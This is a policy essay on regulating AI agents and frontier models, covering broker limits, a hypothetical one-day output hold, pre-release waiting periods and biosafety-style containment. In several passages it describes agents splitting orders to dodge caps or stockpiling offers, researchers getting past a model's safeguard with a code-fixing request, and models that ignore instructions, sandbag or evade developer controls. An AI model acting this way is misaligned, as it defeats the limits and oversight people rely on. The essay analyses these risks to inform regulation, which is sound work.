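Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) quotes FINRA's position that its rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". FINRA's annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, stresses continued human oversight and discusses the risks of AI agents, according to Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* (2026).

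On 27 January 2026 FINRA listed problems specific to AI agents. They may exceed their users' authority, and their decisions can be hard to reconstruct after a mistake. A general-purpose agent may also lack the expertise for complex financial work. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI In* (2026) interprets FINRA as saying that firms remain responsible for supervising agents, even without agent-specific rules.

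Politicians have begun to ask whether the existing rules are enough. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the SEC about investor protection after Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, introduced AI trading tools. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* describes a letter in which Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also raised the issue of accountability for AI developers, whom the Market Access Rule does not cover.

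CFTC chairman Michael Selig said on 12 May that the agency may write new rules on AI, Corso (2026) reported in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*. The agency was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI into trading advice and exchanges, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

Some bills would regulate more than the broker. New York's A3356 lists stock trading among the functions that would need a high-risk licence. The federal Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, introduced in 2023, would instead have treated a model's conduct as that of whoever deployed it. The law on market manipulation often requires proof of intent, which is difficult if a program chose the trades, and WatersTechnology's *Fighting FAIRR* describes the bill as closing this loophole. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

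General-purpose agents would be hard to fit into India's system. A conventional trading algorithm follows a fixed method, which an exchange can test on simulated orders. An AI agent might read the news each morning, choose a new strategy and write a program to carry it out. It would almost certainly be classed as a "black box". If each new strategy counted as a change of logic, the supplier might have to register the agent again every day. If only a change to the underlying model counted, the exchange would have approved something that could trade in almost any way.

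### Are rules for brokers enough?

A broker can block a mistaken currency hedge by the purchasing agent. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler owes €40,000 in three months and the agent mistakenly orders €400,000. If the euro then falls by 5%, the firm loses €18,000 on the €360,000 it didn't need. A broker that capped the firm's total hedges at €60,000 would reject the order. Capping only the size of each order would be weaker, because an agent that saw the rejection might split the hedge into ten orders of €40,000.

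The Market Access Rule would not require that cap, because it covers securities traded on exchanges and similar systems, and this hedge is a private currency contract with the broker. A regulator could fill the gap without licensing the agent by extending the duty to set limits to brokers that sell such contracts.

Brokers cannot deal with every problem. Ten brokers could each enforce a €60,000 limit while one agent built up €600,000 of hedges across them. If 100,000 investors used agents built on the same model, and each agent sold $5,000 of one company's shares on the same news, they would sell $500 million in total without any customer exceeding a limit. An agent with a social media account could spread a false rumour and then trade in small amounts that looked ordinary to the broker. Some cryptocurrency exchanges use no broker and accept orders from anyone with funds.

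Licensing the AI system would help with only some of these problems. Brokers could use a licence number to add up an agent's positions, but an identifier on each order, like India's, would let them do the same without requiring prior approval. If the identifier also named the underlying model, an exchange could see when thousands of agents on one model were selling together. Making the operator responsible for the agent's conduct would deal with false rumours better than a licence would. Licensing would also not help on a cryptocurrency exchange that does not check its users, because it would not check their licences.

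Limits enforced by the broker make a separate licence for the AI largely unnecessary as a guard against ordinary trading errors. The same approach would be harder to apply to the internet or the telephone. A broker can measure an order in dollars before sending it, and a larger order can usually do more damage. Websites and telephone carriers have no measure this simple, because a harmful message can be as short as a harmless one.

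## What would holding an AI system's outputs for one day achieve?

A size limit can stop a mistaken trade but not a harmful email. A regulator could instead impose an output delay, which forbids an operator from sending or publishing what an AI system produces until a fixed time has passed.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to hold all of an AI system's outputs for one day. The closest ideas are in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government on AI agents that deal with one another. It describes "mandatory transaction delays", which would put time between an agent's decision and the resulting action in a market, and "clearance periods", which would let a firm intervene before its agent's deal takes effect. The report gives no length for either, so the one-day rule is best treated as a hypothetical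 design.

### What the rule would hold

Almost everything an AI agent does is an output. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) separates control over what a model says from control over its effects, such as sending a message, executing a trade or changing a database. Delaying effects makes more sense than delaying what the model says. If the delay also covered answers on the user's screen, a wholesaler's purchasing manager who asked which supplier was cheapest would get the answer a day late.

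The rule might therefore cover messages to anyone outside the firm, code that will run on other people's computers, publications such as web pages, and orders, including trades and payments. Each output would be held for 24 hours after the system finished it, and any change would restart the 24-hour wait.

A one-day hold would be impractical for some of the purchasing agent's work. The agent has to send a request to read a web page, so if every request waited a day, it could follow only one link a day. The rule would have to exempt page requests, even though a system can hide customer data in them. In a telephone call, the agent composes each sentence in reply to what the other person has just said, so a one-day delay would end live AI calls and leave only recorded messages.

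Someone has to store the outputs during the one-day hold. The operator could use an ordinary outbox with a timer, which is cheap but easy to override. A cloud company or public body would be more independent, but it would hold the unsent letters and orders of thousands of firms. The rule must also specify whether nobody, a team of reviewers or the general public may read the outputs. In the simplest version, the operator could withdraw an output at any time and a reviewer could block it. Anything that nobody had stopped would go out after one day.

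### How much could reviewers catch?

Holding outputs for one day could give someone time to review them and stop any that are faulty. It could also reduce the system's speed advantage and give other people time to prepare for the outputs' release. Only review can stop a faulty output, and its effect is fairly easy to calculate.

Suppose a system produces λ outputs a day and each is held for D days. Once the system has been running for D days, λD outputs are waiting at any moment. Let c be the share of outputs that reviewers inspect, and F(D) the probability that inspecting a faulty output reveals the fault within D days. If reviewers choose outputs at random, they stop a share cF(D) of the faulty ones. If nobody inspects any outputs, c is zero and the hold only delays the faulty ones, however long it lasts.

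If a customer-service system sends 2,000 messages a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 167 hours. That is a day's work for about 21 people, each working eight hours without breaks. If the system runs all week and each person works five days, the firm needs about 30 reviewers.

Few firms would hire that many. Four reviewers could inspect 384 messages a day, or 19%. If 1% of messages were faulty and the reviewers recognised 80% of the faults in the messages they read, they would stop about three of the day's 20 faulty messages. A longer hold would not help much, because the reviewers could still read only 384 of each day's 2,000 messages. A week-long hold would just keep 14,000 messages waiting instead of 2,000. Extra time can raise F(D), because some faults take a while to confirm, but c depends on the number of reviewers.

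Choosing which messages to read would help more. If a filter picked the 384 riskiest messages for reviewers to read, and these included 70% of the faulty ones, the reviewers would stop about 11 of the 20. A second AI system could read every message, although Reid and colleagues warn that systems built on the same model tend to miss the same problems. An automatic check would take seconds, so the firm would have no reason to hold the messages for a day.

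Many firms don't watch their AI agents closely enough to make use of a one-day hold. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of those they had deployed.

Outsiders can inspect a held output if they can see it. Many programmers use bots such as Dependabot, a tool for projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, to install new versions of the software packages their projects need. This also lets an attacker spread a malicious version quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a "cooldown" feature that makes a bot wait for a set time before it adopts a new version. The package is public during the wait, so anyone can examine it and warn others. A firm could similarly publish new software or a planned price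 change a day before it took effect, but it could hardly publish private emails or letters, so outsiders couldn't check those during the delay.

### What a delay does without inspection

Holding outputs slows the system even if nobody reads them. If each output is held for D days, a task with n exchanges, each depending on the reply to the last, takes at least nD days. With a one-day hold, the purchasing agent would need at least six days to haggle with a supplier over six rounds of email, which the manager could finish by telephone in ten minutes. A fraudster's system that needed thirty messages to win a victim's trust would take at least a month.

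The faster a system is, the more of its relative speed advantage a one-day hold removes. If one system needs an hour for a job and another needs nine, adding a day makes the totals 25 and 33 hours. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found the same effect in a simulation where agents searched for productive steps among many useless ones, and more intelligent agents chose productive steps more often. In a digital setting, where each test was quick, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Adding ten steps that needed slow authorisation reduced the ratio to 2.8. Luuk acknowledges that this is not an empirical model of real AI systems. The delays also applied only to selected steps, rather than to everything the agent did.

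A delay slows a system much less if it works on many separate tasks at once. The purchasing agent could write to all forty suppliers today, and its requests for quotes would all go out tomorrow. A spammer's system that wrote a million emails a day would still send a million a day, starting a day later. An agent could also need fewer rounds of negotiation if it put conditions in its messages, such as a second choice if the first is out of stock.

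Stockpiling would be harder to prevent. An agent could queue ten versions of tomorrow's offer, wait until the day had passed and withdraw the nine that no longer suited it. A limit on withdrawals would stop this, but operators also need to be able to withdraw faulty outputs.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a more direct limit, a cap on the number of actions an agent may take in sequence on its own. A one-day delay loosely approximates that cap. It limits an agent to about thirty exchanges a month when each depends on the one before, but it doesn't limit the total. Neither rule would make negotiations fair. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) cites evidence that more capable AI assistants get better deals for their users, and this would probably still be true if every assistant had to wait a day.

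Other people can use the delay to prepare only if someone tells them what is coming. If an AI system has found a security flaw in a program and the system's operator plans to publish the flaw, a day's notice gives the program's maker time to warn customers or switch off a feature, but rarely enough to write, test and distribute a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days.

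Reid and colleagues hope that transaction delays would also calm unstable markets. In their example, one insurer cuts its price slightly and many shoppers' agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which does the same. A delay would give regulators more time to notice these swings, but it might not make them smaller, because every agent would be acting on the previous day's prices and they would all still switch to the same company at once. Spreading their moves over the day would probably reduce the swings more.

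### Evidence from handguns and bank payments

Some American states make gun buyers wait, usually 3 to 14 days, before they can collect their gun. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, these laws are meant to give an angry or suicidal buyer time to cool off, and to give the police time to check whether the buyer is acting for someone who is not allowed to own a gun.

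Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in state waiting periods since 1970 to estimate that the waits reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. A second test, based on a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states, also pointed to fewer homicides.

Later estimates are much smaller. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* modelled death rates from the fifth year after a law took effect. It estimated that waiting periods changed gun homicides to 0.99 times the rate expected without one (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14) and gun suicides to 0.98 times (0.91 to 1.06). These results are compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a modest increase in deaths. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. *Racial and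 ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, a narrower review, found serious methodological problems in both of the waiting-period studies it covered. The evidence that waiting periods affect suicide is therefore reasonable but not strong, and the evidence that they affect homicide is weaker.

Little of this evidence applies to AI systems, because a faulty system will probably write the same message tomorrow, whereas a person's impulse may pass in two days. The evidence is more relevant to the people who instruct the system. For example, a manager who tells her AI agent to send a furious letter to a supplier may well cancel it by the next morning.

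British banks' power to hold suspicious payments is closer to holding an AI system's outputs for inspection. Banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next working day. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment to the Payment Services Regulations has let them take up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and need time to investigate. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges that result from it.

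It is hard to tell how much money the holds have saved. On 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the power took effect, banks became responsible for refunding most victims of payment scams. That gave them another reason to stop suspicious payments, so a later fall in losses could come from either change.

The design of the British rule is still useful. A bank holds a payment because something about it looks wrong, so its staff can ask the customer a specific question. A uniform delay would hold every payment, and staff would not know which to examine. However, banks have long records of what each customer normally pays, while few firms have comparable records of what their AI agents normally write.

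### Where a one-day rule would fail

A one-day hold cannot reveal faults that don't exist until after it ends. In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated an attack that starts with a harmless script, which uses a software package without specifying a version. After reviewers have approved the script, the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, and the script fetches it on its next run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no malicious code exists anywhere at the time of review. F(D) is therefore zero for any hold that ends before the attacker publishes the malicious version. Requiring the script to name an exact version would prevent the attack with almost no effort.

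Other outputs are useless after a day. If a hospital's system detects that a patient's new medicine reacts badly with an old one, it has to warn the doctor before the patient takes both. In computer security, even a minute can be too long for a defensive system to wait. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites an attack in which the intruder moved between computers in 27 seconds, and a day is about 3,200 times as long.

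A hold also creates a store of valuable secrets. Hackers broke into companies that distribute press releases and copied corporate announcements before publication. In August 2015 the SEC said that people who traded on the stolen announcements had made more than $100 million over five years. A one-day rule for AI outputs could create a far larger store. Suppose someone learned from the held outputs that 100,000 agents were going to sell $500 million of one company's shares tomorrow. If that person borrowed and sold $10 million of those shares today, then bought them back after a 2% fall, they would make $200,000.

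Reviewers would read this information as part of their job, so nobody would have to steal it. Encryption could stop anyone from reading the outputs until the day ended, but it would also prevent inspection, so c would be zero. A regulator that wants inspection has to let some people read the outputs early. It could record what they open, forbid them to trade on it and show each reviewer only a small part of the queue.

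Each of these difficulties is an argument for an exemption, and there would soon be many exemptions. Page requests and answers on the user's screen would be exempt from the start. Hospitals, security firms and traders would have good reasons to ask for exemptions too. If reviewers read every held message and recognised 80% of the faults, exempting 60% of messages would reduce the share of faulty messages stopped from 80% to 32%, assuming faults were equally common in exempt and held messages. Operators would also have an incentive to label routine messages as urgent.

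The exemption for answers on the user's screen may be the widest. The purchasing manager could copy her agent's email into her own account and send it immediately. If she read it first, she would be doing the reviewer's job, but a firm in a hurry could pay someone to send the emails without reading them.

### Matching the delay to the risk

A better rule would hold fewer outputs and make sure that someone looked at them. Reid and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance which actions need human review, such as purchases above a set value, and to accept that this will slow their agents down. In their example, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period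 would give the company a chance to cancel, and it would work well here because the company already knows about its mistake and has a reason to look for the deal.

The bicycle wholesaler could use the same approach. If its agent produced 60 messages and orders a day, checking them all at five minutes each would take five hours. Checking only the three riskiest would take 15 minutes, and each of those could go out as soon as the manager approved it.

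| Output | Uniform one-day delay | Delay by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages | Exempt, or one link a day | None for listed sites |
| Calls for quotes | Live calls impossible | None, but no more than five calls a day to one number |
| Small order from a known supplier | Sent a day late, when the part may have sold out | None |
| First order from a new supplier | Sent a day late, perhaps unread | Held until the manager approves it |
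| Currency hedge | Placed a day late | None within the broker's €60,000 cap; the broker rejects anything larger |
| Price list | Always a day out of date | None, unless a price changes by more than 20% |

The currency hedge is the strongest case for a uniform delay. If the euro moved by 0.5% while the hedge was waiting, the firm's €40,000 bill would change by €200, much less than the €18,000 the firm could lose on a hedge with an extra zero. A day's delay would be worth having if someone read the order and nothing else could stop it, but the broker's cap would stop it immediately. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated markets, where hard limits kept AI trading agents from making price shocks worse without requiring the agents to be slow.

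Sorting outputs by risk requires somebody to foresee the risks. An unfamiliar kind of harmful message would go out at once, and an agent could split a large order into several small ones to avoid the delay. A uniform delay avoids both problems, but it only helps if someone inspects the outputs. Automatic circuit breakers could address some of the risks that sorting misses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a graduated set of them that would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. They could slow down particular agents or, in extreme cases, pause all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the cause.

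Firms might also resist a delay for commercial reasons. Luuk recommends mandatory delays and staged approvals for the most critical digital actions, but expects firms to have an incentive to weaken approval steps that slow them down. The wholesaler might accept 15 minutes of checking a day, but it would have much more reason to get around a rule that made every price on its website a day old.

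## What does a waiting period before a model's release achieve?

The bicycle wholesaler's manager spends 15 minutes a day checking the agent's riskiest outputs, for as long as the agent runs. A regulator could instead have outsiders test the underlying model once, before customers get it. The waiting period is the time set aside for this pre-release review.

With a waiting period before release, one decision covers everything the model does later. Suppose 20 testers work eight hours a day for 30 days, or 4,800 hours. If the model then answers 100 million requests a day for six months, the review takes about a thousandth of a second of human work per answer, compared with five minutes to check one email held for review. But if the testers miss a fault, every customer gets a model with that fault.

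A waiting period gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, so that the developer can fix what they find. It also gives other people time to use the model to repair the things it could attack. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws and software makers get it first, they can start fixing those flaws before criminals have the same tool.

A waiting period does not prevent harm by a model that is still being developed. For example, unreleased OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, so delaying their release would not have prevented it.

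### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a person gave it, but held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, immediately. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

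During the wait, researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing, so the last part of the wait probably achieved little.

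OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not recall a version once people had downloaded it. The large American developers now mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and release a model to some customers before others, so they can still withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer could then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

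The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. A model that was excellent at helping people make pathogens but poor at hacking would therefore not be covered.

Under the order, a developer taking part gives the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to the other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give three and still be taking part. The order does not set how long the trusted partners have the model before public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports, such as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

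The May 2026 draft allowed a wait of up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled after calls from Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day wait would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor, says industry executives wanted about two weeks, while national security officials wanted 90 days. OpenAI supported the original order. The 30-day limit seems to have come from bargaining rather than from an estimate of how long the tests take.

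Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction. But he worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

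### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wants a standards body like FINRA, which supervises American brokers. The federal government would oversee the body, AI companies would provide most of its money, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. He told The Economist, in *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, that an ordinary government agency could not move fast enough or get the right resources.

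The body would classify any model that scored above set thresholds on a group of benchmarks as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its parameters were public. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, which would amount to a licence. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

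The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, was more skeptical of its voluntary first stage, arguing that comparable international bodies had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) did not include the plan in its 4 December list of leading proposals in Congress.

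### Amodei's agency and Anthropic's bill

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei would leave the testing to an agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

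The company's own framework, published the same month, is more detailed (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An evaluator's lack of "sufficient time and/or access" would count as a violation, for which the agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models, but the framework sets no number of days for review. The wait would therefore depend on how long the evaluation takes, although developers and evaluators would probably argue about how much time was sufficient.

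In October Anthropic confirmed that it was showing lawmakers a draft bill based on this framework. According to a Politico report summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Fraud that cost 100,000 small firms $5,000 each would total $500 million, which is below the damage threshold.

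The procedure would have several steps:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess the developer and its models periodically. The developer may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
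4. The judge decides. No other official or agency may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

None of these reported steps makes a developer wait before release. The 72 hours start only when an assessment ends, so customers could already be using a dangerous model while the department prepared its case. However, having to go to a judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives.

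### Congress at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend development and internal use as well as release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could therefore apply to unreleased models like those in the Hugging Face attack.

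In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senate negotiators had also considered letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to a 14 September report (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

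Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would include.

| Scheme | What would hold a model back | Who decides | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
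| Executive order | The developer's offer of up to 30 days' access | Developer | Signed in June; participation voluntary |
| Hassabis | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, later a compulsory test | Standards body | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Government agency, perhaps through a court | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Federal judge | Draft shown to lawmakers |
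| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | House bill, under revision |

### Mythos Preview: time for repairs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, under an early-access programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June, but the public still had no access.

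The case shows that restricted access can give defenders a head start, but it is harder to tell how much this improved safety. After a model finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. If a model found 3,000 flaws and software makers could fix 40 each working day, the repairs would take 75 working days, or 15 weeks, so a 30-day hold would end well before they were finished.

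Which partners get early access also matters. A bank can use it to protect its own systems, but most small firms depend on their software suppliers to find and fix flaws for them. The executive order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches.

### Fable 5: an improvised suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public in June. Within days, Amazon researchers got around one of the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

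The Commerce Department put Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls. The restriction on Fable at first applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone, according to an *Economist* leader reprinted by Mint. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June, the department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic changed its safety protections, and access returned on 1 July. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped overnight and stayed off for 19 days.

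A review before release might have found the problem and would have been much less disruptive. But the researchers' request looked like ordinary programming work, so testers who only asked the model outright to write an attack would have missed the problem. A safeguard that refused all requests like the researchers' would make the model much less useful to programmers. Even with a better procedure, the government could still use export controls again.

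The government also appeared to make OpenAI limit access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes both episodes as improvised regulation.

### Astra: staging by ability

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its own risk framework. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

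The first organisations got the model only a few days before the public, which is far too little time for repairs on the scale of Project Glasswing. The release therefore relied more on the safeguards than on the wait. If someone got around them, as the Amazon researchers did with one of Fable 5's, software makers would have had only those few days to prepare.

### What testers could finish in 30 days

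Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a well-regarded test that simulates breaking into a power station, and a model can attempt it many times in a month. It is much harder to check whether a model ignores instructions or pretends to be less capable than it is. *The Economist* notes that testers rarely examine these traits systematically enough to set a safety threshold. Developing a reliable test and trying it on several models could easily take longer than a month. A laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners handle pathogens could also easily take that long.

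Rare faults are difficult to rule out in any fixed period. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After 100,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Skilled testers find more faults by concentrating on likely weaknesses, but then they can't use a clean result to estimate how often the model will fail for ordinary users.

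Testers could save time by starting on an unfinished version, though later training might change the results. They could also keep testing after release, as Hassabis and Amodei both expect. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can fix a fault or withdraw access, so review before release doesn't have to find everything. A longer wait is much easier to justify if the developer publishes the parameters, because it can't fix or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

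The best argument for a 30-day wait is that testers would find the worst and most obvious problems fairly early. They would probably find fewer problems in the tenth week than in the first, unless they spent that week testing something new. But a longer wait would allow more repairs to other people's software, and those repairs could remain useful long after 30 days.

### What rivals would gain

A waiting period is less of a burden when it applies to every model. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 120 days. If only one model is delayed by 30 days and its successor arrives on time, that model loses a quarter of its time as the developer's newest product. If every model is delayed by 30 days, each still has its full 120 days. Like a uniform delay on outputs, this makes every release later but no less frequent.

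A voluntary wait is more expensive for the company that accepts it, because a competitor that doesn't wait can sign up its customers. Hassabis hopes the prestige of being classed as a frontier lab will persuade companies to take part. That might work for a wait of a few days, but prestige is unlikely to make up for losing large customers for a month.

The same problem exists between countries. The *Economist* leader puts China's best models only months behind America's. If the gap were six months, a 30-day wait would give up a sixth of America's lead in what customers can buy, and a 90-day wait would give up half. The loss in research would probably be smaller, because a developer can use its unreleased model to help build the next one. Some rivals also train their own models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. They can't do this with a model they can't access, so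 a wait would delay some of them too.

### Would long holds make the jump larger?

*The Economist* argues that long holds could themselves be dangerous, because societies adapt best to AI when it improves gradually. It warns that if regulators held back several generations of models as advanced as Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would "unleash chaos". The editorial considers a permanent block unworkable but calls an evaluation period followed by staggered release "a good start".

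The objection combines two problems that depend on different features of a rule. The advantage of early access grows with the length of the wait. If a new generation appears every 120 days, a 30-day wait puts people with early access a quarter of a generation ahead of the public, and a 360-day wait puts them three generations ahead. The size of each jump in what the public can use depends on how regularly models are released. If every model waits 360 days, the public still gets one generation every 120 days. A sudden jump happens when a regulator blocks all releases for a year and then allows three generations at once.

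A short, fixed wait would therefore avoid most of the harm that *The Economist* describes, whereas an open-ended suspension, like the one on Fable 5, could cause that harm if it lasted long enough. If each review were expensive, even a short wait could make the jumps somewhat larger, because developers would save up small improvements and submit them together. A regulator could reduce that incentive by exempting minor updates, though it would have to decide which updates were minor.

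The argument for gradual change can also support a wait. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have been a sudden change for the makers of the software it could break into. Giving access to a few companies, and then to 150 more organisations, let at least some of those makers adapt first. Staged access is therefore more useful than a single hold that ends on one day, provided that more organisations keep getting access. A regulator could set a date for each stage in advance and allow an extension only if testers had found a specific danger and somebody was working to fix it.

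## Can containment levels for AI work like biosafety levels?

A waiting period does not contain a new model while the developer's staff and outside testers run it, so a regulator could also assign each AI system a containment level. The idea comes from biology, where laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSLs). BSL-1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and BSL-4 is for the most dangerous, such as the Ebola virus.

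### How a laboratory chooses its level

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard American guide to laboratory biosafety, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Its core principle is that a laboratory should assess the risk of each planned piece of work, because no single document can cover every combination of risk and precaution.

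*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an earlier edition, explains how a laboratory assesses risk. The laboratory first considers how easily the microbe infects people, how ill they become, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It also looks at the procedure, because ordinary steps such as mixing or spinning a sample can put invisible droplets into the air. In experiments with one mixing device, careless use produced about 200 times as much spray as careful use. The laboratory then considers whether its staff are skilled enough and its equipment works.

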